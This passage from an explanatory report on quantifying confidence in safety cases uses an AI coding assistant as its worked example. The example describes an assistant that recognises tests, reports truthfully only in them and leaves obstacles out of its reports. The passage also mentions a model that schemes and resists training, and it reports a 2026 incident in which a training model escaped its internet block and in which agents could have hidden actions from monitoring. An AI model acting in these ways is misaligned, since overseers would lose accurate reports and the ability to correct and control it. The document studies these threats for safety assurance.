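Every formula needs someone to supply the probabilities at the bottom of the argument. To estimate them, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, set to produce varied answers, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to the copies whose answers had changed least from round to round.

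To validate the panel, they tested it on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were posted after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended that October, so it could not have read the answers. The panel's forecasts were better calibrated than those on Metaculus, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. This was so even though the Metaculus forecasters had more recent news. The panel was more likely to be wrong when its members disagreed more, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

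Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that each of the eight defeaters in the cyberattack template would be sustained. The estimates for seven of them were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that a model might scheme and resist further training, was 19%. Across ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each defeater was between four and seven percentage points.

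Anyone can rerun the method, but consistent answers need not be accurate. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a technique that always reports "medium confidence", which is perfectly repeatable but measures nothing. Fifty copies of one model share the same training, so a mistake the model learned will appear in every role. Favouring the copies that changed their answers least also rewards stubbornness as much as knowledge. Even a well-calibrated forecaster can be not much good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The seven defeaters are very different doubts, so such close estimates may mean that the panel hardly distinguished between them.

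The validation questions also differ from those in a safety case. Metaculus questions concern public events with clear outcomes, whereas the developer needs to know whether its own staff would follow a shutdown procedure under pressure. Barrett and colleagues regard the validation as preliminary and suggest using human experts alongside the models. A newer model might forecast better, but someone would have to test it on questions from inside AI companies, where few outcomes are public.

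### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to carry confidence up the argument, most of which use Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory. These methods address different weaknesses of the simple rules.

A **Bayesian network** is a diagram with a node for each uncertain statement and arrows for direct dependence. The analyst gives a probability for each node that has no incoming arrows, and a table for every other node that lists its probability under each combination of the nodes pointing to it. Software then calculates the rest. Suppose the coding assistant's logs have a 90% chance of being complete. If they are, the audit and the training records each have a 95% chance of being reliable, separately from each other. If the logs are incomplete, each has a 20% chance. The probability that both are reliable is

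0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.2² ≈ 0.82.

Each has a probability of 0.875 on its own. For both together, the product rule would give 0.77, and subtracting the sum of their doubts from 1 would give 0.75. The network gives a higher figure because it models the two as usually succeeding or failing together.

This accuracy requires more estimates. A node with ten incoming arrows, each from a yes-or-no statement, needs a table of 1,024 rows. Analysts can save work by approximating the table with standard formulas, but they then have to justify the formulas. One proposal that Graydon and Holloway examined needs twelve nodes, nine probabilities and a table for every step of reasoning, and a real argument may have thousands of steps.

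**Dempster–Shafer theory** lets an assessor represent missing information by dividing a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "undecided". If the assessor puts 0.7 on true, 0.1 on false and 0.2 on undecided, belief in the claim is 0.7 and its plausibility, which is the total not assigned to "false", is 0.9. If nobody knows anything about a claim, its belief is 0 and its plausibility is 1. In an ordinary network, the analyst might enter 0.5 both for that claim and for one with strong but evenly balanced evidence.

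Analysts often use Dempster's rule to combine separate assessments. They multiply the amounts, discard contradictory combinations and rescale the rest. The rule assumes that the sources are independent, but the researchers who proposed one such technique admit that this is often untrue in safety arguments. A developer worried about shared defeaters would therefore do better with a network, while one who mainly wants to show how much remains unknown might prefer Dempster–Shafer theory, though neither method supplies the missing estimates.

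### How a formula can hide a failed test

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve such techniques in a 2016 NASA report, which was published again in 2017. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, and one uses weighted averages. For each technique, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the proposers' example and then altered it. They kept the original weights and settings as far as they could, so that nobody could blame an odd result on misuse.

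One technique, from Ayoub and colleagues, uses Dempster–Shafer theory. In the altered example, the top claim is that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all 21 identified hazards of a system. Each of 20 hazards has a formal verification (a mathematical check of the design) as evidence, and the last has fault analysis and tests. Assessors rate each item of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, and they give each verification 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively.

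Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the verification for one hazard had gone badly, with a sufficiency of only 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.9. Finally, they kept this result but treated nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard.

| Example | Sufficiency of the top claim | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 hazards have good evidence | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
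| One verification turns out badly | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same, with nineteen good hazards merged | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

The bad result hardly affects the top claim, although that claim covers all the hazards and there is strong evidence that one remains. Sufficiency is still far above uncertainty, so the technique would rate the argument as acceptable. Merging the nineteen hazards into one changes the rating to unacceptable, even though the system and the evidence are the same. Equal weights may partly explain this, since a bad result counts for much more among three hazards than among 21. But the proposers used equal weights in their own example and gave no other guidance.

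If we read these sufficiency figures as probabilities, the product rule does not hide the failure. The probability that all the hazards are under control cannot exceed the probability for the worst one, so the total could not exceed 0.05. Merging hazards can still distort the result. Nineteen separate claims at 0.8 give a product of about 0.014, while an assessor who sees the same verifications as a single item might give it 0.8. A consistent assessor would give the merged claim the probability that all nineteen are true, but in practice people are likely to judge each item as it is presented.

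A technique based on Bayesian networks failed differently. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another technique considers whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled the hazard list, but not what that information shows, so a record of their incompetence would count in favour of the list.

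Only two of the groups proposing a technique had collected data on whether it worked. One had 31 master's students assess arguments, and found that the formula differed from the students' judgements about as much as the students' own judgements differed between a first and second attempt. However, the group apparently used the same answers to set up the formula and to test it. The other group collected only opinions. After a presentation, 13 of the 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate.

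Graydon and Holloway accept that a counterexample shows only that a technique can fail, not that it usually does, and they do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. They argue that those who propose a technique must show that ordinary analysts get trustworthy results from it, and that few proposers say how to use the resulting confidence figure. Without that guidance, a reader who learns that confidence is 80% doesn't know whether that is enough to put a system into service.

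### Numbers only for sound arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these techniques fail because their users try to use one calculation both to decide whether the argument holds together and to measure how much confidence it deserves. Probability is poorly suited to the first task. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers therefore judge whether the argument is sound, with every defeater resolved or openly accepted, before anyone calculates confidence in it.

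This order prevents the worst of the results above. The failed verification would not pass the threshold for evidence, so the claim about that hazard would be unsupported, and so would the top claim. The engineers would have to deal with the hazard before anyone could hide it in an average. Nobody could accept the side-claim that the hazard list is complete while giving it a probability of 0.1%. The check also reduces the risk that an unstated condition is treated as certain when the probabilities are multiplied, because reviewers look for missing side-claims first. It does not fix the problem of merged hazards, which comes from how people estimate.

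By this standard, Barrett and colleagues probably should never have assigned a number to their fragment. A developer who sees a 40% chance that monitoring would miss a new kind of attack can hardly accept successful monitoring as a premise. Barrett and colleagues assume the fragment is sound to demonstrate the arithmetic, which is fair, but the low total mostly confirms a weakness already visible in one part of the fragment.

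An assurance case is either sound or not, but confidence in a sound case can vary. If a developer accepts weaker evidence for every claim, the case may remain sound, but confidence in it should fall. Numbers can represent this drop, and Bloomfield and Rushby find them most useful for less critical systems, where a developer wants to save money on evidence and needs to know how much confidence it loses by doing so. Numbers can also help an author find the weakest part of an argument. For this purpose, the Clarissa/ASCE tool lets an author working on an unfinished case keep, lower or set to zero the confidence figure for a claim with an open defeater, and see how far the effect spreads.

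The 2026 version of *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* keeps soundness and the search for defeaters as the main tests of a case, with probability as an additional tool. Bloomfield and Rushby report that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Avoiding them is a reasonable minimum, but it does not show that claims with a calculated confidence of 0.9 are true nine times out of ten.

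Confidence expressed in words can be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers were seriously worried about seals in cold weather but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. With a figure for the coding assistant, executives would at least know what its developer means by "confident", but they would still need to see the estimates it is based on.

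## Combining several weak lines of evidence for the same claim

The coding assistant's five lines of evidence are honesty tests, log audits, studies of the model's internals, user complaints and training records. They all bear on the same claim, that fewer than 5% of the assistant's reports are false, and any one of them could support it alone if it were strong enough. Extra lines can therefore raise confidence in the claim. This differs from an argument that needs several claims to be true together, where each extra claim is one more thing that could be wrong. How much confidence rises with extra lines depends mainly on whether one mistake could make several of them misleading at once.

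### Five lines that fail separately

Suppose each line of evidence has a 0.9 probability of passing, meaning that its results favour the claim, if the claim is true, and a 0.3 probability if it is false. (All the figures about the assistant are illustrative.) One pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises a prior probability of 50% to 75%, still too low for most people to release a product.

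The ratios multiply if the lines are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim. This means that if someone already knew whether the claim was true, learning that one line had passed would not change their probability that another would pass. Five passes then have a joint ratio of 3⁵ = 243, which raises the 50% chance to 243/244, or about 99.6%.

### One defeater behind all five

Now suppose the developer has not released the assistant yet, so all five lines of evidence come from staged sessions. For example, the auditors read logs of trial sessions, and the complaints come from paid testers. If the assistant recognises every session as a test and reports truthfully only in tests, all five lines will look the same as if the claim were true.

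Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 0.2 chance that the assistant does this. For a fair comparison, each line should be as informative on its own as before, so its overall chance of passing when the claim is false stays at 0.3. Its chance of passing when the assistant does not recognise the tests, r, must then be lower:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × r = 0.3, so r = 0.15.

If the claim is true, all five lines pass with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. If it is false, they all pass with probability

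0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.118.

The joint ratio is therefore about 5 instead of 243, and the chance that the claim is true is only 83%.

| Lines that have passed | Joint ratio, independent lines | Chance the claim is true | Joint ratio, shared defeater | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.96 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.996 | 5.0 | 0.83 |

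With k lines, the ratio for the shared defeater is 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/6)ᵏ), where 1/6 is 0.15 / 0.9. The ratio never rises above 1 / 0.2 = 5, however many lines the developer adds. The first few passes nearly rule out the possibility that the assistant misreports everywhere, but no number of passes can distinguish an assistant that recognises the tests from one for which the claim is true, because each pass is equally likely in both cases. After five passes there is still a 17% chance that the claim is false, and test recognition accounts for more than 99.9% of that chance.

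The passes are also evidence that the assistant recognises tests. An honest assistant may recognise them too, but this does no harm. If the prior probability of recognition is one in five whether or not the claim is true, five passes raise it to one in three.

### When the lines disagree

Real evidence is often mixed, and a shared defeater changes how much an unfavourable result should count.

| Result | Chance the claim is true, independent lines | Chance the claim is true, shared defeater |
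|---|---|---|
| Five passes | 0.996 | 0.83 |
| Four passes, one failure | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Three passes, two failures | 0.36 | 0.68 |

If the lines are independent, a failure is seven times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true (0.7 against 0.1), so each failure greatly lowers confidence in the claim. If the lines share a defeater, test recognition, then one failure after four passes barely changes confidence. By then, test recognition is almost the only remaining reason to think the claim is false, and an assistant that recognises tests fails a line as rarely as an honest one.

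Assuming independence exaggerates confidence when the lines agree, but gives the lower figure when two of them fail. The second case applies only to unfavourable results that the developer could put down to chance. An audit that found false reports in a fifth of a large random sample would come close to refuting the claim, whatever the results from the other lines.

### Attack the shared defeater before adding lines

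Suppose all five lines have passed and the developer has time for one more weak study, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The study could take any of three directions, and the table assumes a favourable result in each.

| Next study | Joint ratio | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| A sixth line that test recognition could also defeat | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| A check on whether the assistant recognises tests | 13 | 0.93 |
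| A line that test recognition cannot affect | 15 | 0.94 |

A developer should therefore try to rule out the shared defeater, or find evidence that it does not affect, before adding more lines of evidence that it could undermine. Running another set of honesty tests instead is tempting because it is usually the easiest study to do.

A stronger check that cuts the chance of test recognition from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the highest possible ratio from 5 to 50. Five passes then have a ratio of about 50, and the claim has a 98% chance of being true. For the check to achieve this, a clean result must be about twelve times as likely when the assistant does not recognise tests as when it does. For example, if the check comes out clean 90% of the time for a model that does not recognise tests, it can come out clean at most about 7% of the time for one that does. The developer could measure the second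 rate on copies of the model trained to behave better whenever they recognise a test.

After release, the auditors can read logs of real work and the complaints come from customers, so test recognition could undermine only the honesty tests, the study of internals and the training records. Those three have a joint ratio of about 4.9. The audits and complaints each multiply that ratio by 3, which gives a total of about 44 and a 98% chance that the claim is true. This total is almost nine times what the same five kinds of evidence gave before release. The developer would still have to check the other shared defeaters in the same way, starting with gaps in the logs.

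### Multi-legged arguments

Safety engineers call each line of this kind a leg, and the whole a multi-legged argument. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two legs to support a claim about the software that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. A British defence standard suggested basing one leg on mathematical proof and the other on statistical testing. Yet when Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examined the practice, they knew of no formal theory behind it. (They had presented an earlier version of the paper in 2003.)

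They started from an analogy with hardware. A reactor may have two separate protection channels, either of which can shut it down, so an accident requires both to fail. Similarly, engineers who rely on two legs accept a false claim only if both legs wrongly support it. In both cases, the benefit of adding the second depends on how often the two fail together.

Bloomfield and Littlewood say that two legs would be independent if each gave 90% confidence alone and they gave 99% together. The doubts would then multiply: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They doubt that real legs behave like this. The rule also ignores what people believed beforehand. Suppose the developer already gave the claim an 80% chance, and each line alone would raise this to 90%. Each line then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.25, and two independent lines raise the chance to about 95%. Multiplying the doubts counts the developer's initial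 confidence twice. The 99% figure is right only if the developer started at 45%.

### 4,603 tests and a second leg

Bloomfield and Littlewood's main example is a protection system that should fail less than once in a thousand demands (occasions on which it has to act). Testers put it through 4,603 demands and see no failures. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each demand would have only a 1% chance of passing this test (0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01), so the testers claim 99% confidence. Their claim depends on the test demands being independent of each other and representative of real ones.

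If α is the doubt that the tests leave when this assumption holds, and p is the probability that it fails, then

doubt about the claim ≤ α × (1 − p) + p.

The formula is conservative because it counts the claim as false whenever the assumption fails. With α and p both at 0.01, the doubt is about 0.02, twice the doubt from the test results alone. Further tests reduce α but not p, so the doubt never falls below p. The same limit kept the coding assistant's joint ratio from rising above 5.

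The second leg is a mathematical proof that the program does what its formal specification requires. If the specification correctly captures what the engineers need, the program has no faults. The two legs together mislead only if the specification is wrong and the tests also mislead:

doubt ≤ α × P(only the specification is wrong) + P(both assumptions are wrong).

If each assumption has a 0.1 chance of being wrong and α is 0.01, its value after 4,603 tests, the tests alone give 89.1% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%.

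| Chance that both assumptions are wrong | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (they are independent) | 98.9% |
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.10 (they always go wrong together) | 90% |

In the last row the tests add nothing to the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood use a weaker test, with α = 0.1, to calculate the independent case. In that case the tests alone give 81%, and both legs together give 98.1%.

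The second leg can be weaker than a proof. When engineers cannot run enough tests, Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest adding extensive static analysis, in which software examines the program's code without running it. They do not calculate this case, but their method extends to it. Static analysis finds only some kinds of fault, so suppose it leaves a doubt of 0.05 even when its assumptions hold. It would then give 85.5% confidence alone and about 97.7% when combined with the 4,603 tests, if the two legs' assumptions are independent.

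The legs can also depend on each other through the evidence. One failure in testing refutes the proof's claim that the program has no faults. The testing leg can still support its claim after the same failure if the testers run more demands, since one failure and 6,635 successes give 99% confidence in the target of one failure in a thousand demands. For the coding assistant, one false report would likewise refute an argument that it never misreports, but would hardly affect an argument that it does so less than 5% of the time.

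Bloomfield and Littlewood expect assumptions to fail together more often than they would by chance. For example, engineers who discover that their tests did not represent real use have learned that they "do not understand things well", and should also trust their specification less. One remedy is to choose argument legs whose assumptions are unlikely to fail together, but legs that assume less usually need more evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood are also wary of relying on many different people. Physicists around the world measured constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, and were still overconfident about how accurate their measurements were.

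### How favourable evidence can lower confidence

An extra line of evidence can weaken the case for a claim. Suppose the developer expects an assistant that meets its target to misreport about 2% of the time, and one that misses it to misreport 10% of the time. There is a 1% chance that the grading software is broken and accepts every report. The developer gives the assistant a 90% chance of meeting its target if the grader works, but only 50% if it is broken, because a team that overlooked a broken grader has probably overlooked other problems too.

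The grader then finds no false reports in 300 sessions. If the grader worked, even a good assistant would get this result only about 0.2% of the time (0.98³⁰⁰). A broken grader would give it every time, so the probability that the grader is broken rises to 83%. Confidence that the assistant meets its target falls from about 90% to 59%, which is lower than if the grader had found a few false reports.

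Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found the same effect in a Bayesian network for testing and proof. Their network includes the "oracle", the means of judging whether each test result is correct. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence in the system from 0.996 to 0.668, because such a long run of successes suggests that the oracle is missing failures.

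The network links the oracle to the specification, since engineers who misunderstood what the system should do would probably get both wrong. This link largely determines how much a second leg adds. In one example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, compared with 4% if they were independent. The proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the tests alone leave 0.074. Using both lowers the doubt to 0.062, so the proof adds rather little to the tests.

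Littlewood and Wright also give a more encouraging example, in which each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and both together leave only 0.045. They describe the link between specification and oracle as positive here too, but the probabilities they print make it negative. The oracle has a 71% chance of being correct when the specification is wrong and only 38% when the specification is right. With a positive link of the same size, their formula gives a combined doubt of about 0.09. The large benefit therefore comes from legs that tend to fail at different times, which is hard to arrange when the same engineers write the specification and the oracle.

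In a third example, adding a successful proof to successful tests lowers confidence.

| Evidence | Confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands |
|---|---|
| None | 0.800 |
| The proof succeeds | 0.966 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.967 |

Each leg raises confidence when it is the only one, yet together they justify less than the tests alone. The reason lies in what a successful proof suggests about the specification:

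1. The model cautiously assumes that a program always passes verification against a wrong specification. Against a correct one it almost never passes unless it is perfect, and in this example perfect programs are rare.
2. A successful proof is therefore over a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong. After the tests alone, the chance of a wrong specification is about 0.04%, and the proof raises it to 3.7%.
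3. A wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, and the model assumes that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.
4. The proof thus casts doubt on the tests, which had provided most of the confidence.

Littlewood and Wright begin their explanation with the tests, which slightly increase doubt about the specification and so weaken the proof. Their intermediate figures show a far larger effect in the other direction.

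They found the example by a numerical search and admit that its starting beliefs may not be realistic. They take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce the same effect. It does not arise for every claim either. If the claim is that the system never fails, failure-free tests cannot lower confidence in it, because in their model a perfect system always passes:

P(perfect | passes) = P(perfect) / P(passes) ≥ P(perfect).

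The coding assistant's target allows some false reports, so it lacks this protection. If the graders find no false reports, the assistant's developer should check that they can catch ones planted as a test before using the result.

### The dependence is itself a guess

The answer in the coding assistant calculation depends on the 0.2 chance that the model recognises every test, a figure nobody measured. The table shows how the answer for five passes changes when the developer changes that figure and keeps everything else about the individual lines of evidence the same.

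| Chance of the shared defeater if the claim is false | Joint ratio | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 73 | 0.987 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.950 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.908 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.833 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.769 |

Each line has a likelihood ratio of 3 in every row, so the developer can't find out which row is right by studying the lines one at a time. Littlewood and Wright make the same point about their network. They could split the two-legged model into two single legs, but had no standard way to rebuild it from those legs, because somebody has to supply the links between them as additional information.

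The best source of that information would be a record of earlier models for which several lines all passed, and of how those models later behaved. A developer with no such record has to judge from how the lines were produced. Reuse of the same material in several lines is an obvious warning sign. In *Safety Justification Frameworks*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a plan for nuclear control systems that combines evidence of following standards, evidence of correct behaviour and evidence that hazards are under control. They acknowledge that these three kinds of evidence are not completely independent, since engineers may use information collected for one in the others.

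This is a serious objection to reporting a figure such as 83%, and Littlewood and Wright see their own results as a strong warning against naive trust in such calculations. Even their simplified network required an expert to supply twelve numbers. But Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that nobody can assess a risk properly without putting a figure on confidence in the claims behind it. Refusing to estimate the dependence does not avoid the problem, because someone who is impressed by five favourable results has usually assumed, without noticing, that the dependence is close to zero.

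The calculation is easier to defend when the developer works backwards from the confidence the decision requires. If the decision requires 95% confidence and the starting chance is 50%, the table shows that the probability of the shared defeater must be no more than about 5%. Reviewers can then debate whether anyone has good grounds for a figure that low, without having to agree on an exact one.

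### Ranking evidence by the doubts it removes

The alternative is to leave out the numbers and list which doubts each line of evidence removes and which doubts none of them removes. Assuming each line is sound within its scope, the list for the coding assistant might look like this.

| Way the claim could be false | Removed before release by | Removed after release by |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant often misreports short tasks | Honesty tests | Honesty tests, log audits |
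| It often misreports at the end of long sessions | Log audits | Log audits |
| Training rewarded it for false reports of success | Training records | Training records |
| It represents a report as false internally but gives no outward sign | Study of internals | Study of internals |
| It misreports in ways that users notice and object to | Testers' complaints | Customers' complaints |
| It misreports when it does not think it is in a test | None | Log audits |
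| It leaves obstacles out of its reports | None | None |

One body of evidence is better than another if it removes every doubt that the other removes and at least one more. By this rule, the evidence after release is better than the evidence before it. If each body of evidence removes a doubt that the other does not, the rule does not rank them, and a reviewer has to judge which doubt matters more.

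As on Cohen's scale, repetition adds nothing, because a sixth set of honesty tests would leave the same two rows empty before release. The last row also needs attention, because people overlook omissions and so all five lines fail together there, even after release.

Counting doubts is a poor way to judge combined evidence. Goodenough and colleagues call their keypad argument multi-legged because the design review and the user logs each support its claim. In 2013 they were still investigating why such arguments seem to justify more confidence, yet adding the logs makes their own score look worse. The review alone has two doubts, both removed, which they score as 2|2. Logs that show no user errors add four more doubts, two of which remain, so the score becomes 4|6. (If the argument's author had listed possible user errors as a doubt from the start, the review alone would score 2|3, which still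 leaves fewer doubts standing than 4|6.) Someone judging by the scores alone might therefore discard the logs, even though they support the claim.

Even without a count, the list is poorly suited to weak evidence because reviewers can only mark each doubt as removed or not. A line with a likelihood ratio of 3 does not remove a doubt, so a strict reviewer would leave its row empty. Five such lines would leave every row empty, although together they could justify 99.6% confidence if they shared no defeater. A lenient reviewer would fill the rows and overstate what each line had established. The list helps reviewers find doubts that several lines share, but they need an estimate, however rough, to judge whether weak evidence has made those doubts small enough.

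## Deciding what to do about the doubts that remain

Someone has to decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept, and Assurance 2.0 requires them to decide openly. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers design a system to survive two faults on a mission. Experience suggests that this is enough, but the engineers are left with a residual doubt because a third fault is always possible and more analysis will not rule it out.

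Because an accepted doubt no longer blocks a claim, an assurance case can support the conclusion that a system has no critical faults even when the accepted doubts include some that might have exposed one. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this oddity but justify it on the grounds that someone has already judged the risk (the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do) to be insignificant. If that judgement was careless, a defective case will look sound.

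### Sorting and grading the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into three kinds. A deductiveness doubt is that a step does not guarantee its conclusion, usually because it leaves out a possibility such as the third fault. An evidential doubt concerns a small weakness that recurs across many pieces of evidence. For example, static analysis raises false alarms that people must check by hand, and they may sometimes dismiss a real fault. An interior doubt is that a logically valid step may not apply to the system in question. If reviewers have identified every residual doubt, then

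P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

If the list of doubts is complete, the claim can be false only if at least one of them is correct. As with the sum of doubts, adding their probabilities gives a cautious estimate of the chance that the claim is false. If the three probabilities are 2%, 1% and 1%, that chance is at most 4%. A doubt that nobody listed could raise it above 4%.

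Barrett and colleagues suspect that three kinds of doubt are too few for advanced AI. They tentatively add contextual doubts, which concern outside conditions that the developer cannot control. These overlap with deductiveness doubts, since a third fault may also come from the environment. A separate category is still useful because it prompts reviewers to ask how conditions might change after release.

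| Kind of doubt | Example for the coding assistant | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | The assistant may misreport in a way that nobody has listed | Accept it only if the search for doubts was good |
| Evidential | Graders occasionally pass a false report | Measure how often, then accept it if the total effect is small |
| Interior | The assistant may report less truthfully to users than in tests | Investigate before release |
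| Contextual | Customers may start running much longer sessions | Limit session length, or track it |

Bloomfield and Rushby would not let the developer accept the interior doubt in this table. They might tolerate a step with a weak written justification, but if reviewers suspect that the step itself is wrong, the consequences could be serious and someone has to find out whether it is.

The developer next grades the risk from each doubt. A doubt is **significant** if it alone exceeds the threshold for concern, and the developer must then remove it or reduce the risk. A **minor** doubt falls below the threshold, but many together could exceed it. Doubts are **negligible** if even a large number of them would not matter, as with a code checker's style warnings. Minor doubts may remain only while their combined risk is manageable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten might be acceptable where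 a hundred would not be. For example, if each minor doubt adds at most 0.2% to the chance that the claim is false, ten add at most 2%, but a hundred could add 20%.

For each remaining doubt, a developer can accept it and record why, fix the system or the argument, or refuse to release the system.

The grades depend on estimates that are often hard to make. Engineers can study how often sensors fail, but they can hardly say what harm an unknown software fault would do. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend expert judgement for now, and note that the experts only need to establish that a risk is well below the threshold. That is easier than estimating the risk exactly, but the experts still need some idea of the worst that could happen.

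### When the doubt is about monitoring

Barrett and colleagues found a case where nobody may be able to estimate the risk of accepting a doubt. The cyberattack template relies on monitoring because a developer cannot test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose reviewers doubt that monitoring would detect a new kind of attack within a day. To accept this as a residual doubt, they must estimate how likely such an attack is to go undetected for that long and how much harm it would do. But they know too little about new attacks to estimate either, which is also why the template relies on monitoring. Barrett and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other harms from advanced AI.

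Doubts about monitoring are realistic. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training got around its internet block and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. The following month, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

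A developer can reduce the doubt by staging attacks that the monitor's builders have never seen and counting how many it detects. Some doubt would remain, because real attackers may be more inventive than the testers.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest arguing that the system and its surroundings are resilient enough. They do not develop the idea, but if something limits the harm regardless of its cause, reviewers can assume the worst about likelihood and still have an upper limit on the risk. For example, the coding assistant might work only on a copy of the user's files, with automatic backups. An unforeseen mistake could then destroy at most the work done since the last backup. This does not help with irreversible harms, such as leaking a password to an attacker.

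### From confidence to a forecast

Even when every doubt has been dealt with, a claim that a system is free of faults does not tell a regulator how long it will run safely. Let c be the confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a critical failure, and q the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use. If uses are independent, then

P(no failure in n uses) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

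The first term does not shrink as n grows. With c = 0.9, there is at least a 90% chance that the system never has a critical failure, however long people use it. But a regulator who approves ten aircraft types on this basis should expect about one of them to have a fault that could cause a critical failure. A record of failure-free use can provide evidence that even a faulty system would fail rarely.

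Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a starting distribution for q, which is hard to justify. **Conservative Bayesian inference** avoids this by using the distribution that gives the most pessimistic forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo, whose result Bloomfield and Rushby use, proved that this worst-case distribution puts all the probability on a single value of q.

An example is the simple program suggested earlier, which records the coding assistant's commands and attaches the real test results to its reports. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the program has no fault that could attach a wrong result, and it has handled 10,000 sessions without an error. For a forecast covering the next 10,000 sessions, the worst case is a fault that causes an error about once in 14,000 sessions. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for another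 10,000 sessions. This fault has a 0.487 chance of staying hidden for 10,000 sessions and a 0.237 chance of staying hidden for 20,000, so

P(next 10,000 sessions without an error) ≥ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) ≈ 0.974.

The table gives the worst-case forecast for longer and shorter periods after the same 10,000 error-free sessions, and for engineers who start with less confidence.

| Further sessions | Chance of no error if c = 0.9 | Chance of no error if c = 0.5 |
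|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| 90,000 | 92.9% | 60.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.5% | 51.6% |

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the forecast stays well above c if c is over 0.9 and the uses already observed make up more than a tenth of the total. The third row is on that boundary, where the record adds only about three percentage points. For a million further sessions, the record adds almost nothing, so nearly all the confidence comes from the assurance case.

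Aircraft regulators face a much larger gap between past and future. A successful type may make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, but flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that regulators do not need to forecast the whole lifetime at once. They need enough confidence for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a forecast for the next six months and a larger fleet. The program could expand in the same way, from 10,000 sessions to 20,000 and then to 40,000, with a worst-case forecast of 97.4% each time the total doubles. (Multiplying these forecasts together would be too pessimistic, because no single fault is the worst case at every stage.)

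A failure ends this sequence because it proves that the system had a fault. Aviation authorities then order a repair or, in extreme cases, ground the fleet, as they did with the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the 737 Max in 2019. In a statistical model by Peter Bishop, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Bloomfield and Rushby add that none of this works without a genuine safety culture, which they think was missing with the 737 Max.

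### Why the forecast weakens for a language model

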